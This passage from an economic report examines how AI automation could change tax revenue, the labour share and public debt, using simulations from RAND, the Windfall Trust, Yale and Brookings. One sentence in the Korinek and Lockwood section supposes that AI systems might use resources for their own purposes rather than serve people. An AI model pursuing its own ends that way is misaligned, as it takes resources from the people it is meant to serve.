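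The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) confirms that an immediate write-off amounts to a zero tax rate at company level on investment that shareholders fund. If the company borrows the money, it can also deduct the interest, and the rate becomes negative. A US law passed in 2025 made full immediate write-offs permanent for equipment, software and research. The Congressional Research Service estimates the share of the return on a new corporate investment that goes in tax over its life, including the taxes that investors pay, for an investment that only just earns enough to be worth making:

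| Corporate investment | Before the 2025 law | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Packaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
| Commercial and health-care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% |

A negative figure is a subsidy. A company that automates with software now pays very little tax on an ordinary return on that investment.

That condition matters a lot for AI. If the $100 server brings in $150, the company still saves $21 in tax at the start but pays $31.50 a year later. The write-off effectively exempts the ordinary return from tax, but not economic rent, which is the profit above that return. The low rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to the revenue from an AI company with large monopoly profits. It would pay close to the full rate on most of those profits, though perhaps not for years, because a company that earns $100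 and spends it all on new servers has no taxable profit that year.

Shareholders can also postpone their part of the tax, because they owe nothing on a share's rise in value until they sell it. If a share rises 7 percent a year for 30 years and the owner pays 23.8 percent tax on the gain once, at the end, the investment grows by about 6.2 percent a year after tax. A yearly tax of about 12 percent on the gains would have the same effect, so waiting halves the rate. If the owner dies before selling, US law resets the purchase price to the value at death, and the heirs never pay income tax on the earlier gain.

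Some owners pay little or no tax. Axios points out that retirement accounts and charitable endowments hold much of American capital. If the product manager's pension fund owns shares in the company that replaced her, the government may collect nothing at the shareholder stage.

Companies can also reduce their taxes by shifting profit. A company can transfer its software or patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay that subsidiary to use them, which lowers its profit at home and raises it where the rate is low. AI models are easy to transfer because they are software. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* cites estimates that such practices cost governments $100 billion to $240 billion a year worldwide. It gives an effective tax rate of about 15.6 percent for both Apple and Google. Over 80 percent of Google's corporate tax goes to the United States,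 which supplies less than half of its revenue. The United States may therefore lose some tax on profit booked abroad, but most other countries could find that the profit is usually booked elsewhere.

Economists disagree about whether the tax code gives firms a reason to automate. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that it does and that the United States has automated too much as a result. According to Muresianu's critical summary in Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, they estimate that labour is taxed at an effective rate of 25 percent, while the rate on capital fell from 15 percent in the 1990s to about 5 percent. Muresianu replies that firms can deduct wages in full too, and that until recently they had to spread the deduction for most machines over several years.

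He is right about the firm's deductions. After the 2025 law, a dollar of wages and a dollar of software reduce taxable profit by the same amount. But the worker also pays income and payroll tax on her wage, and her employer has to offer enough to cover those taxes, while the ordinary return on the software is almost untaxed. This difference is what matters to a finance ministry, and it supports Acemoglu and colleagues. Their estimates also suggest, however, that tax bias has a limited effect. Moving to the taxes they consider best would raise employment by 4 percent but the labour share by less than one percentage point.

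### Why the price of AI matters

In the example so far, the AI costs nothing to run. Suppose instead that it costs $10 to do work that a firm used to pay a worker $100 to do.

If a single company controls the AI, it can charge nearly as much as the worker earned, say $95. The supplier makes a profit of $85 and the firm saves $5, so $90 of the old $100 wage has become profit. Much of that is economic rent, a kind of profit that write-offs do not shelter from tax. At a 15 percent rate, the two companies pay $13.50 in tax, and the true figure might be higher.

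If several companies sell equally good AI, they undercut one another until the price is close to $10. The firm now saves $90, but its rivals can buy the same AI and cut their prices. The firm has to match them, so the $90 goes to customers and yields no corporate tax. Price and Suresh also warn that AI sold near the cost of running it could replace or undercut many existing firms, in which case governments would also lose tax on the profits those firms make today.

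The outcome that is best for consumers brings governments the least tax. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) formalizes this point by estimating how productive AI would have to become for taxes on its profits to fund a basic income worth 11 percent of GDP. Monopoly lowers that threshold because it creates more profit to tax, and competition raises it.

The ranking changes for a country that imports its AI. If a foreign supplier has a monopoly, it receives $95 of the Portuguese bookkeeper's old wage. With cheap AI, $90 stays in Portugal, with either the accounting firm or its customers. If licensing rules protect the firm from competition, it can keep the money as profit, which Portugal can tax. The United States, home to several leading AI companies, might therefore collect more tax if AI were expensive, while most other governments would collect more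 if it were cheap.

### What happens as labour matters less

If machines could eventually do nearly all economically valuable work, the labour share could keep falling, to well below 47 percent. Korinek and Lockwood ask what public finance would look like in that case. They do not claim that it is certain, and they note that people may still want some things made by humans.

They begin with the most a government could ever raise from a tax on labour. A higher rate brings in more from each dollar of wages but leads people to work less, so beyond some point it reduces revenue. In their simple model, the revenue-maximising rate is 1/(1 + ε·s), where s is again the labour share and ε measures how strongly people respond. The most the tax can raise, as a share of output, is s/(1 + ε·s). Here is what that gives with ε = 0.5, meaning that when people keep 10 percent more of each dollar they earn,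 they work about 5 percent more:

| Labour share | Rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 78% | 44% |
| 47% | 81% | 38% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

In this model, as the labour share approaches zero, the best labour tax rate approaches 100 percent and the revenue approaches zero. Korinek and Lockwood put total US tax revenue at about a quarter of GDP. A labour tax alone could raise that much in the model until the labour share fell below about 29 percent.

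No government could get near these limits, because voters would not accept a rate of 80 percent on all wages. The Windfall Trust reports that taxes on labour average 34.9 percent of labour costs across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If the labour share fell from 57 to 47 percent, a government at that average would need a rate of about 42 percent to collect the same share of national income from wages. That rate is arithmetically possible but would be very unpopular, so after a fall of that size a government is more likely to be limited by politics than by economics.

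If labour's share shrinks much further, Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on spending to replace taxes on wages as the main source of revenue. People spend income from both wages and investments, so a consumption tax reaches both. A constant 25 percent tax added to prices has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on all wages combined with a one-off 20 percent tax on existing wealth. Unlike a tax on the ordinary return to capital, it doesn't make saving less attractive.

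In the final stage Korinek and Lockwood describe, even taxing consumption stops working because there is little human spending to tax. This could happen if a few owners who already have everything they want reinvest almost all their income, or if AI systems use resources for their own purposes. The government would then have to tax the AI capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree, since people benefit only from what is taken, but taking too much slows the tree's growth. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax is about 4 percent of the capital each year, and it depends only on how much people prefer consumption today to consumption later. The figure rises to about 11 percent if the capital is very productive and the model uses a different assumption about how readily people accept delay.

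Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that if output grew fast enough, labour income might rise in dollars even as its share of output dwindled. The government would then collect more from wages than it does today, but less relative to the size of the economy.

### Why wages might hold up

Other economists doubt that the labour share would fall so far. One argument comes from a framework by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Bastani and colleagues adapt for their own model. The framework treats an economy as a list of tasks. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which lowers the labour share. But new technology also creates tasks, and if people do these better than machines, the share recovers. ITIF argues from history, noting that the US labour share stayed largely between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, through the arrival of computers and the internet.

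That record is somewhat reassuring, although ITIF starts its calculation at 57 percent, the bottom of the range. The argument also depends on people having an advantage in the new tasks. Spreadsheets could not learn the jobs they created, but an AI system that learns new work as quickly as a person might take over new tasks as soon as they appear. The more general AI becomes, the less we can infer about it from earlier technologies.

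The bottleneck argument does not depend on new tasks. Suppose a house needs $50 of design and $50 of physical building work, and neither can replace the other. If AI cuts the cost of design to $5, the house costs $55, and building work makes up 91 percent of the price instead of half. As AI gets better at design, a smaller share of each house's price goes to AI. Dynan and colleagues cite Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who showed that capital's share of income might settle well below 100 percent even with nearly complete automation.

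Whether this protects tax revenue depends on what the bottleneck is. Workers receive the money if it is the time of electricians and nurses, but owners receive it if it is land, power stations or chips. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) similarly argues that income shares will depend strongly on which inputs AI complements. If displaced office workers all retrain as electricians, electricians' pay may fall, as in Marinescu and Körding's paper at the IMF workshop. A progressive income tax would then bring in less even with a constant labour share, as in the taxi example.

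Higher wages also raise governments' costs. In Bastani and colleagues' main model, companies can get as much capital as they want at the world price, and automation raises wages even as the labour share falls. If the amount of capital is fixed, wages fall instead. Schools and hospitals rely on people more than most businesses do, so higher wages make them relatively more expensive, while richer voters want more of what they provide. If governments meet that demand at today's tax rates, the EU's combined budget deficit grows by nearly 1 percent of output, while output rises by 12 percent. Almost all of the increase in the deficit comes from the gap between labour and capital taxes. If governments held public services at their present level, the deficit would shrink, unless foreigners owned the new capital. Some of the income would then leave the country, and the deficit could grow.

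## Simulations in which revenue falls

To estimate AI's effect on a country's budget, researchers have to make assumptions about how many people will lose their jobs, what those people will do next and who will end up with the money. Price and Suresh have done this for the US federal government and the Windfall Trust for an average OECD country, and both conclude that revenue could fall substantially. An earlier paper, *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, July 2025), calculated what extra unemployment benefits would cost 34 OECD countries, but did not account for the tax revenue lost when people lose their jobs.

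| | US federal budget | Average OECD country | 34 OECD countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assume | How many workers AI displaces, whether they find new jobs, how suppliers price AI | Six sets of assumptions about AI and where its gains go | Unemployment rises by 0 to 20 percentage points |
| What they calculate | Income, payroll and corporate tax receipts | Ten years of tax revenue, before and after support for workers | The growth needed to pay for the extra benefits |
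| Output | Can hold steady while prices fall | Grows | Grows by an extra 0.1 or 1 percent a year, for comparison |
| Who loses work | Well-paid office workers above all | Workers in a typical country | No distinction by pay |
| Government response | Recommended separately | Support for displaced workers, no specific tax reform | Benefits at 2019 rates |

### New jobs and the price of AI

Price and Suresh model four scenarios, which differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether suppliers sell AI at monopoly prices or at the cost of running it. They apply these scenarios to a hypothetical economy in which AI displaces all human labour, and to a transitional one in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce.

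The table below gives a rough estimate of the fall in revenue, based on only two ratios. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026), a brief on the same four scenarios, puts taxes on labour at about two-thirds of federal revenue. This is a better starting point than the main study's 84 percent, which includes tax on capital income. The second ratio is the tax on a dollar of profit relative to a dollar of wages, which is about half if corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the tax on labour. The estimates are not from RAND's simulation, and they assume that displaced workers earned average pay and that nothing else changes.

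| Change in federal revenue if AI displaces | AI at monopoly prices | AI at cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of workers, who find new jobs at half their old pay | 0% | −3% |
| 10 percent of workers, who find no new jobs | −3% | −7% |
| All workers, who find no new jobs | −33% | −67% |

Even in the bottom row, where nobody has a wage to live on, the government still collects some revenue, because a third of its revenue does not come from labour.

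It is optimistic to assume that displaced workers would earn only average pay. RAND names software developers and financial professionals among the people AI would hit hardest, and says the real risk to the budget is that AI replaces the top 10 percent of earners. Suppose that this top 10 percent pays two-fifths of all tax on labour. If AI displaced them, suppliers sold the AI at cost and none of the displaced workers found new work, federal revenue would fall by about 27 percent, instead of the 7 percent calculated with average pay.

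#### Why the corporate rate would have to double

Capital income is taxed less than wages because wages bear payroll tax as well as income tax, and companies can use write-offs and profit shifting. At the illustrative rates used earlier, 26 percent on labour and 15 percent on capital, the rate on capital would have to rise by about 70 percent to match the rate on labour. That is not far from a doubling, although the 15 percent includes some tax that shareholders pay.

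Matching the rates would solve the problem only in the monopoly scenarios, because suppliers that sell AI at cost have no profit to tax.

Cheap AI can also eliminate profits that governments tax today. An accountancy firm with sales of $1 million might pay $600,000 in wages and $300,000 in rent and other costs, leaving a profit of $100,000. At the same illustrative rates, the government collects $156,000 on the wages and $15,000 on the profit. If customers can get the same work from an AI service for $50,000, the firm closes and the government loses that $171,000, along with some of the tax the firm's landlord used to pay.

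The customers keep the $950,000 they no longer spend on accountants. If they spend it on kitchens and holidays, it becomes someone else's taxable wages and profits. If they save it because they fear for their own jobs, total spending falls. Price and Suresh warn that GDP in dollars, and federal revenue with it, could then shrink even though the country produces as much as before. In that case, they recommend that the government or the central bank support spending, but cautiously, because doing so could add to the debt. The revenue loss in the at-cost scenarios therefore depends partly on how well the central bank keeps total spending from falling.

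Falling spending is also a danger in the monopoly scenarios. Most households live on wages, so job losses reduce sales at businesses that have nothing to do with AI, and both federal and state revenue fall.

#### Would displaced workers find new jobs?

In the table, the government breaks even if AI is sold at monopoly prices and displaced workers find jobs at half their old pay.

ITIF (2026) considers permanent job loss highly unlikely, because most workers displaced by earlier technologies moved into other occupations and industries. Total employment held up in those earlier waves, but the people who lost their jobs often did badly. The working paper by Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues cites research on American areas whose factories lost business to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007, where the damage to employment and incomes was still visible in 2019. It also cites Israeli studies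 of mass layoffs between 1999 and 2009, in which older and higher-income workers suffered particularly severe losses.

Lasting losses of this kind make the half-pay row more relevant than either of the extremes.

### When the profit goes abroad

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses the United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, as its example of a country that owns its AI, where the profits stay in the country and the debate is over how to share them. Most OECD countries buy their AI from abroad, and the Windfall Trust is worried about these countries.

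In the trust's simulation, published in June 2026, total tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat under the most favourable assumptions and up to 15 percent lower under the least favourable. The loss reaches 28 percent when the cost of supporting displaced workers is included. The trust stresses that these are not predictions and offers an interactive version in which readers can change the assumptions.

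In the trust's account, revenue falls for the same three reasons as in the $100 example: profits are taxed less than wages, some money goes to companies abroad, and some goes into lower prices. If the labour share again falls from 57 to 47 percent, the revenue formula gives a 5 percent fall in revenue relative to output when domestic owners receive the extra profit, and a 12 percent fall when foreign owners receive all of it and the home government taxes none of it. Output would have to grow by 5.5 percent to offset the loss in the first case and by about 14 percent in the second. Foreign ownership is therefore very likely a large part of any scenario as bad as the trust's worst.

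That worst case is harsher than it looks from the 15 percent figure. Suppose the trust is comparing revenue with what the country would have collected without AI. If the loss grows steadily from zero, revenue in the tenth year would have to be about 27 percent lower for the ten-year total to be 15 percent lower. In the simple formula, with no growth in output, this requires the labour share to fall from 57 to about 35 percent, with all of the difference going abroad untaxed. If output grows, as it does in the trust's account, the shift would have to be larger. The formula leaves out taxes on spending, so the trust may reach its figure with a smaller shift, but the shift would still be very large for a single decade.

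The trust expects the effect to vary a lot around the average, depending on each country's tax structure, demographics, room in its budget, and terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports). A country that sells the copper that data centres need might do rather well, while one that sells call-centre services and buys AI could do worse than the average.

Monopoly helped the US Treasury in RAND's scenarios, but it can hurt public finances in Bastani and colleagues' model, which treats AI profits as a separate kind of income with its own tax rate. Public finances improve if governments tax these profits more heavily than ordinary returns on capital, and worsen if they tax them less. If AI profits replace ordinary returns that are worth 5 percent of output and taxed at 15 percent, the government gains 0.3 percent of output by taxing the profits at 21 percent. It loses 0.75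 percent of output if the supplier is abroad and the profits go untaxed.

### The cost of supporting displaced workers

In the trust's figures, support for displaced workers increases the loss by up to 13 percentage points, if the 15 and the 28 percent belong to the same scenario. In a country that collects a third of GDP in tax, that would be about 4.3 percent of GDP a year. The trust calls its spending assumptions relatively modest.

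A 2025 study by Greenberg Gelbwaser, a former chief economist at Israel's finance ministry, and colleagues offers a simple benchmark for the cost of higher unemployment. It divides each country's 2019 spending on unemployment benefits by its unemployment rate to get the cost of one percentage point of unemployment, as a share of GDP. It then multiplies that cost by an assumed rise in unemployment of up to 20 points and calculates how much extra growth would cover the added spending over ten years.

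For Australia, each extra point of unemployment costs 0.2 percent of GDP. A rise of 12.5 points would cost 2.5 percent, which the authors say would take extra growth of about 0.25 percent a year to offset. They compare these growth requirements with two forecasts of AI's effect on growth, a cautious 0.1 percent a year from Daron Acemoglu and an optimistic 1 percent. With growth above 1 percent, no country's budget gets worse, even with 20 points more unemployment.

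This conclusion is too reassuring because the paper mixes up two kinds of percentage. It gives benefit costs as shares of GDP, but it assumes that 1 percent more GDP brings in 1 percent more revenue. In a country that collects 40 percent of GDP in revenue, 1 percent more revenue is only 0.4 percent of GDP, so the country needs two and a half times as much growth as the paper calculates.

| | Cost of 10 points more unemployment, % of GDP | Extra yearly growth needed, as published | The same if revenue is 40% of GDP |
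|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Belgium | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.68% |
| Australia | 2.0 | 0.20% | 0.50% |
| France | 1.8 | 0.18% | 0.45% |
| Italy | 0.9 | 0.09% | 0.23% |
| United States | 0.4 | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| United Kingdom | 0.2 | 0.02% | 0.05% |

If unemployment rose by 20 percentage points, Germany and Belgium would each need growth of 1.35 percent a year, so growth at the optimistic forecast rate would no longer be enough. The corrected figures are still not alarming for most countries.

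A low cost in this table mostly reflects low unemployment benefits. According to the paper, the most exposed countries, such as France, Belgium and Finland, have strong safety nets. The British figure is also probably too low, because the United Kingdom supports many unemployed people through universal credit, a general benefit that also goes to people in work. All the figures come from a year when unemployment was fairly low and usually brief. After years of high unemployment, a government might extend or cut benefits.

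The bigger omission is that tax revenue in the simulation depends only on the size of the economy, so it doesn't change when income moves from workers to owners. The authors acknowledge that this may overstate how much growth helps. Suppose a country collects 40 percent of GDP in revenue and half of that comes from work, in line with LBBW's comparison. If one worker in ten lost an average job, the government would lose 2 percent of GDP in tax, before collecting anything on the profits. Benefits for the same people would cost about 1.2 percent of GDP, the average across the 34 countries. The study counts only the benefits, which are usually the smaller of the two losses.

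It also treats each year separately. Borrowing that 3.2 percent of GDP every year for ten years would add roughly 32 percentage points to a government's debt ratio, before interest.

The Windfall Trust's spending is large by this measure. At an average cost of about 0.12 percent of GDP per percentage point of unemployment, 4.3 percent of GDP would pay ordinary unemployment benefits to more than a third of the workforce. In the trust's worst case, either a huge number of people lose their jobs or, more likely, support goes well beyond today's benefits. The trust mentions income transfers, retraining and expanded safety nets.

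Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues also calculate the cost of more generous support, in which 10, 50 or 100 percent of the workforce receives $1,000 a month. Paying everyone would take 15 percent of GDP in a country that produces $80,000 per worker, and half that share in one that produces $160,000. They therefore find the strain most severe in the poorer OECD countries. They conclude that a full basic income would probably be unnecessary if unemployment rose only moderately, and very hard to afford if it rose a lot. They propose instead that workers build up savings to draw on when they lose their jobs to AI, which would shift some of the cost from the budget to the workers.

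### What governments would do about it

None of the three studies models a government that changes its taxes as revenue falls. Price and Suresh recommend reforms, but their simulation varies only employment and the price of AI. The Windfall Trust declines to recommend specific reforms because countries differ too much. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues keep today's benefit rules even when unemployment is 20 percentage points higher, though governments would probably change them.

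Holding current policy fixed is a reasonable way to build a warning, because a budget office has to do so to test whether that policy is sustainable. The 15 percent is therefore the gap a government would have to close, not a forecast of what it would eventually collect, since governments rarely let revenue fall for ten years without changing tax rates.

Governments might still respond late or badly. The trust warns that countries that wait for proof of mass displacement may have only drastic options left, and lists printing money, capital controls, austerity and default. No other warning in these studies comes as close to Ramli's decades of instability, and it is a judgement about politics. A tax simulation can estimate the shortfall that might lead a country to default, but it can't predict whether a parliament would raise VAT first.

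The studies also cannot show how likely their scenarios are. They are better at showing that revenue depends more on whether displaced workers find decent jobs and where the profits end up than on the exact number of jobs lost.

### Job losses and growth together

The simulations are weakest on growth. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues vary unemployment and growth independently, so in one of their cases AI puts an extra fifth of the workforce out of work while adding 0.1 percent a year to output. That could happen if AI only took over existing work and the people it replaced stayed idle, because the economy would then produce about what it did before. But companies with AI cheap enough to replace those workers would also use it for work that was never worth paying a person to do, which would raise output.

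*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Anthropic Institute, avoids this problem. It models the US economy up to 2030, calculating growth, wages, unemployment and the labour share from assumptions about how quickly AI improves and how disruptive it is. With modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15 percent a year, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent.

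Their model gives no figures for tax revenue, but the formula gives a rough estimate. At the illustrative rates, a fall in the labour share from 60 to 45 percent cuts revenue by 7.6 percent relative to income. The economy would have to grow by 8.3 percent to make up for it, which would take about seven months at 15 percent growth a year.

Rising pay would also help revenue. Bastani and colleagues point out that a progressive income tax takes a larger share of wages as they grow, unless the government raises its thresholds at the same pace. Under the invented tax schedule from the first section, a 20 percent raise from 60,000 to 72,000 increases a worker's income tax by 60 percent, from 8,000 to 12,800. Dynan and colleagues, whose results are milder, combine displacement with faster productivity growth, greater inequality and a higher capital share.

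Seven months is surely too optimistic. An economy growing by 15 percent a year would be buying vast amounts of chips and power stations, and US companies could write off much of that spending immediately, so taxable profits would lag far behind output. Nearly a fifth of cognitive workers would need support in the meantime. The growth would also be uneven. A country that buys all its AI from abroad could have similar unemployment to the United States but far less new income to tax.

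## Simulations in which public finances improve

Several American studies published between May and July 2026 start from the growth that AI might bring, and most find that it would leave the federal budget in better shape than otherwise. In the harshest scenario of the most detailed study, by Dynan and colleagues, AI puts millions of people permanently out of work and the owners of capital keep all the gains. Even then, the debt ratio after 30 years is 49 percentage points lower than in the official projection.

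### Four scenarios over thirty years

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056 under current law. Dynan and colleagues add to this projection faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. CBO expects TFP in private business outside farming to grow by 1.1 percent a year, including 0.1 percentage points from AI over the next decade. Their four scenarios raise that rate and differ in who loses work and who gets the extra income.

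| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Fewer people working | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt ratio after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | – | – | – | – | 175% |
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | 136% |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | +16% | 126% |
| Jobs go and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | +16% | 126% |
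| Permanent job loss | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | +35% | 126% |

Inequality improves the budget here because the richest fifth of households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for all households, so an extra dollar of income brings in more tax if it goes to a rich household.

The last two scenarios assume that job losses do not reduce GDP. In the third, the remaining workers make up for all the lost work by working longer or becoming more skilled. In the fourth, firms make up for it by buying more machines. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, acknowledge that on this assumption displacement could be very costly for workers "without independently changing the government budget outlook". If the lost work did reduce GDP, debt would fall by less.

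The 6 percent is also a little low. It is the sum of a 2-point rise in the unemployment rate and a 4-point fall in the share of adults who are in the labour force. Only about 62 percent of American adults are in the labour force, so a 4-point fall shrinks the labour force by more than 6 percent. Together with the rise in unemployment, this reduces employment by about 8 percent. Correcting this would not change the debt figure, which doesn't account for job losses.

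### Where the improvement comes from

In the first scenario, higher revenue accounts for only 2 of the 39 points by which debt falls. Rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets, but after three decades this adds 0.14 percent of GDP to revenue. Another 7 points come from GDP growing relative to the existing debt, net of the cost of the higher interest rates that usually come with faster growth. The remaining 30 points come from government spending growing more slowly than GDP.

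Part of that lag is set by law. A new retiree's Social Security pension reflects past wage growth but then rises only with prices, so rapid growth leaves older retirees further behind workers. Much of the rest comes from how CBO makes projections. In Dynan and colleagues' simulation, discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and includes defence, research and transport, falls from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent by 2056.

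Discretionary spending outside defence has roughly kept pace with GDP for six decades, and defence spending has done so for three. The simulation assumes that spending will lag behind GDP, so Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may prove "at least partly illusory". If spending kept up with GDP, only about 9 points of the 39-point improvement would remain, and debt would reach about 166 percent of GDP instead of 136.

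Douglas Elmendorf, who ran CBO from 2009 to 2015, made the same point in an interview with The Center Square, an American news service. He said growth from AI can improve the budget if Congress does nothing about the disruption, but he neither expects nor recommends that Congress do nothing. He also said he would now assume a bigger productivity boost from AI than CBO does.

Even with the spending lag, debt keeps rising in all four scenarios. Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* notes that 126 percent of GDP would be higher than at any time in American history, including the peak after the Second World War. It also says that debt falls most when income shifts from labour to capital, but this misreads the results. The second scenario reaches the same 126 percent with half the extra growth and no such shift. In the fourth scenario, the shift to capital cancels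 the whole benefit of growing faster than in the second.

### A 15 percent tax on capital

The result of the fourth scenario depends heavily on the tax rate that Dynan and colleagues apply to capital income. They calculate this rate from two kinds of income.

The first is the ordinary return on new investment. CBO estimates that this return is taxed at about 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings, and the authors use 10 percent as a rough average.

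The second is income from assets that already exist, together with economic rent. If a company earns $100 of this income, it pays 21 percent corporate tax and has $79 left. Its shareholders then pay capital gains tax. Rich households pay 25.9 percent on average, but the authors assume that delay and inheritance cut the rate to about a third of that, or 9 percent. Shareholders pay $7 on the $79, which brings the total tax to $28.

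If half the income from AI is of each kind, the average rate is 19 percent. Adjusting for tax evasion lowers it to 15 percent, which is 42 percent below the 25.9 percent rate in the second scenario.

If the government taxed the new income at 25.9 percent, debt would end up at about 81 percent of GDP, which is 94 points below the projection instead of 49. Each extra percentage point of tax therefore lowers debt by roughly 4 points. The half-and-half split between ordinary returns on new investment and economic rent is a guess. Debt would end up only about 20 points below the projection if all the income were ordinary returns, taxed at about 8 percent after evasion, and nearly 80 points below if it were all economic rent, taxed at about 22 percent.

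Large monopoly profits would push the rate toward the high end. But AI companies invest heavily in chips and software, which the 2025 tax law taxes far more lightly than buildings, and this would push the rate toward the low end. In their paper for Brookings, a Washington think tank, Korinek and Lockwood describe a hypothetical future in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus. That would leave little profit to tax, whatever the rate.

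In the fourth scenario, with the added capital income taxed at 15 percent, revenue grows in dollars but shrinks as a share of GDP. For example, if the economy would have produced $100 without the extra AI growth, the government would have collected $20.60. AI adds $35 of capital income, on which the government collects $5.25. Its total revenue of $25.85 is a quarter higher than it would have been, but only 19.1 percent of the larger GDP. The debt ratio still falls because spending lags GDP by even more than revenue does. This scenario starts by doubling the effects of the second one. If doubling turns the 30 points from slow-growing spending into about 60, spending accounts for more than the entire 49-point improvement. If Congress kept spending in line with GDP, the country would probably end up with more debt than CBO projects.

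### The cost of displaced workers

Dynan and colleagues leave out the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs. The Yale Budget Lab estimated that cost in a May 2026 report, which Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes. The lab took its assumptions from a survey of economists and technologists. It assumed that productivity would grow by 2.5 percent a year for five years, up from 1.8 percent over the past decade. The effect on debt then depends on whether people stay in work and how much the government pays those who do not.

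| | Debt ratio in 2035 |
|---|---|
| No AI surge | 118% |
| AI surge, many leave the labour force, $42,400 a year for each | 112% |
| AI surge, many leave the labour force, $5,500 a year for each | 108% |
| AI surge with full employment | 100.3% |

The smaller payment matches what the government now spends per unemployed worker, and the larger one matches what it spends per retiree. With full employment, the deficit would shrink to 3.7 percent of GDP in 2035, compared with 6.2 percent without AI.

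In Yale's model, debt stays level if people keep working, but cutting support for displaced workers would not keep it level. Raising the payment to these workers from $5,500 to $42,400 adds only 4 points to the debt ratio, so cutting it from $5,500 to nothing would save about half a point, and debt would still reach about 107 percent of GDP. Most of the difference between 100 and 112 percent comes from the loss of the workers' output and the tax they would have paid. The figures in the table therefore do not fit the claim by Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*, that AI could stop the debt from rising only if the government gave up supporting displaced workers.

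In July, Iselin and Nunn of the same centre looked at revenue alone. In their rapid-growth scenario, GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year and federal revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion (3.3 percent) higher than CBO projects, according to TaxProf Blog. If growth is slow, revenue hardly changes. Axios notes that CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year, about ten times the gain.

The gain would be about twice as large if labour kept its present share of income, so the shift to capital reduces it by roughly $216 billion. In the revenue formula, with illustrative tax rates of 26 percent on labour and 15 percent on capital, a loss of that size corresponds to a fall of about 6 percentage points in the labour share within four years. Revenue still rises despite this fall, which would be large by historical standards.

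### A larger boom, and what cancels it

The largest improvement in these studies comes from *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper by Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026). They estimate that a once-in-a-generation jump in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to about 2 percent by 2036. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the saving in that year at $2.2 trillion. That is nearly 5 percent of the GDP expected in 2036, more than the 4-point fall in the deficit, presumably because the deficit would otherwise have grown.

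That estimate treats AI like any earlier technology that made the economy more productive. Harris and colleagues then simulate a shock that disrupts the labour market, one that mainly improves health, and one that combines all three. They identify five effects of AI that would cancel part of the saving. Bove reports figures for four of them:

- People live longer, which adds 3 million people of retirement age by 2036.
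- About 6 million fewer people work.
- Heavy investment pushes up interest rates and adds about $60 billion to the cost of servicing the debt.
- An arms race in AI adds more than $350 billion to defence spending over the decade.

The fifth effect is the shift of income from wages to more lightly taxed capital. According to Pringle (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix the $40*, the five effects together would cancel half to two-thirds of the improvement, leaving a saving of $0.7 trillion to $1.1 trillion.

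Together, these effects cancel at least $1.1 trillion of savings in 2036, of which interest and defence account for perhaps $100 billion. At the $42,400 per retiree in Yale's report, 3 million more retirees would cost about another $130 billion. If all these figures belong to the same scenario, most of the lost saving must come from fewer people working and the lower tax rate on capital, which are the two channels in Ramli's argument. In this model, they cancel a large part of the saving from a boom, but not all of it.

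The effect of longer lives is especially uncertain. An earlier paper, *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025), looked only at how AI might change death rates, the price of health care and the demand for it. By 2044 the annual deficit could be 1.63 percent of GDP higher or 0.82 percent lower, depending on which of these changed most. Cheaper treatment saves the government money, but treatment that extends lives adds years of pension payments.

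An article in Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, gives a smaller estimate of the revenue from growth alone. An extra percentage point of productivity growth each year would raise federal revenue by $834 billion in 2036, or 1.8 percent of GDP. That would cover about a fifth of the deficit, which the article puts at $4.4 trillion. The faster productivity growth would also barely offset the growth the United States is losing as its population ages, birth rates fall and immigration declines, so even a strong AI boom might only return economic growth to its earlier rate.

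### How far ITIF's test goes

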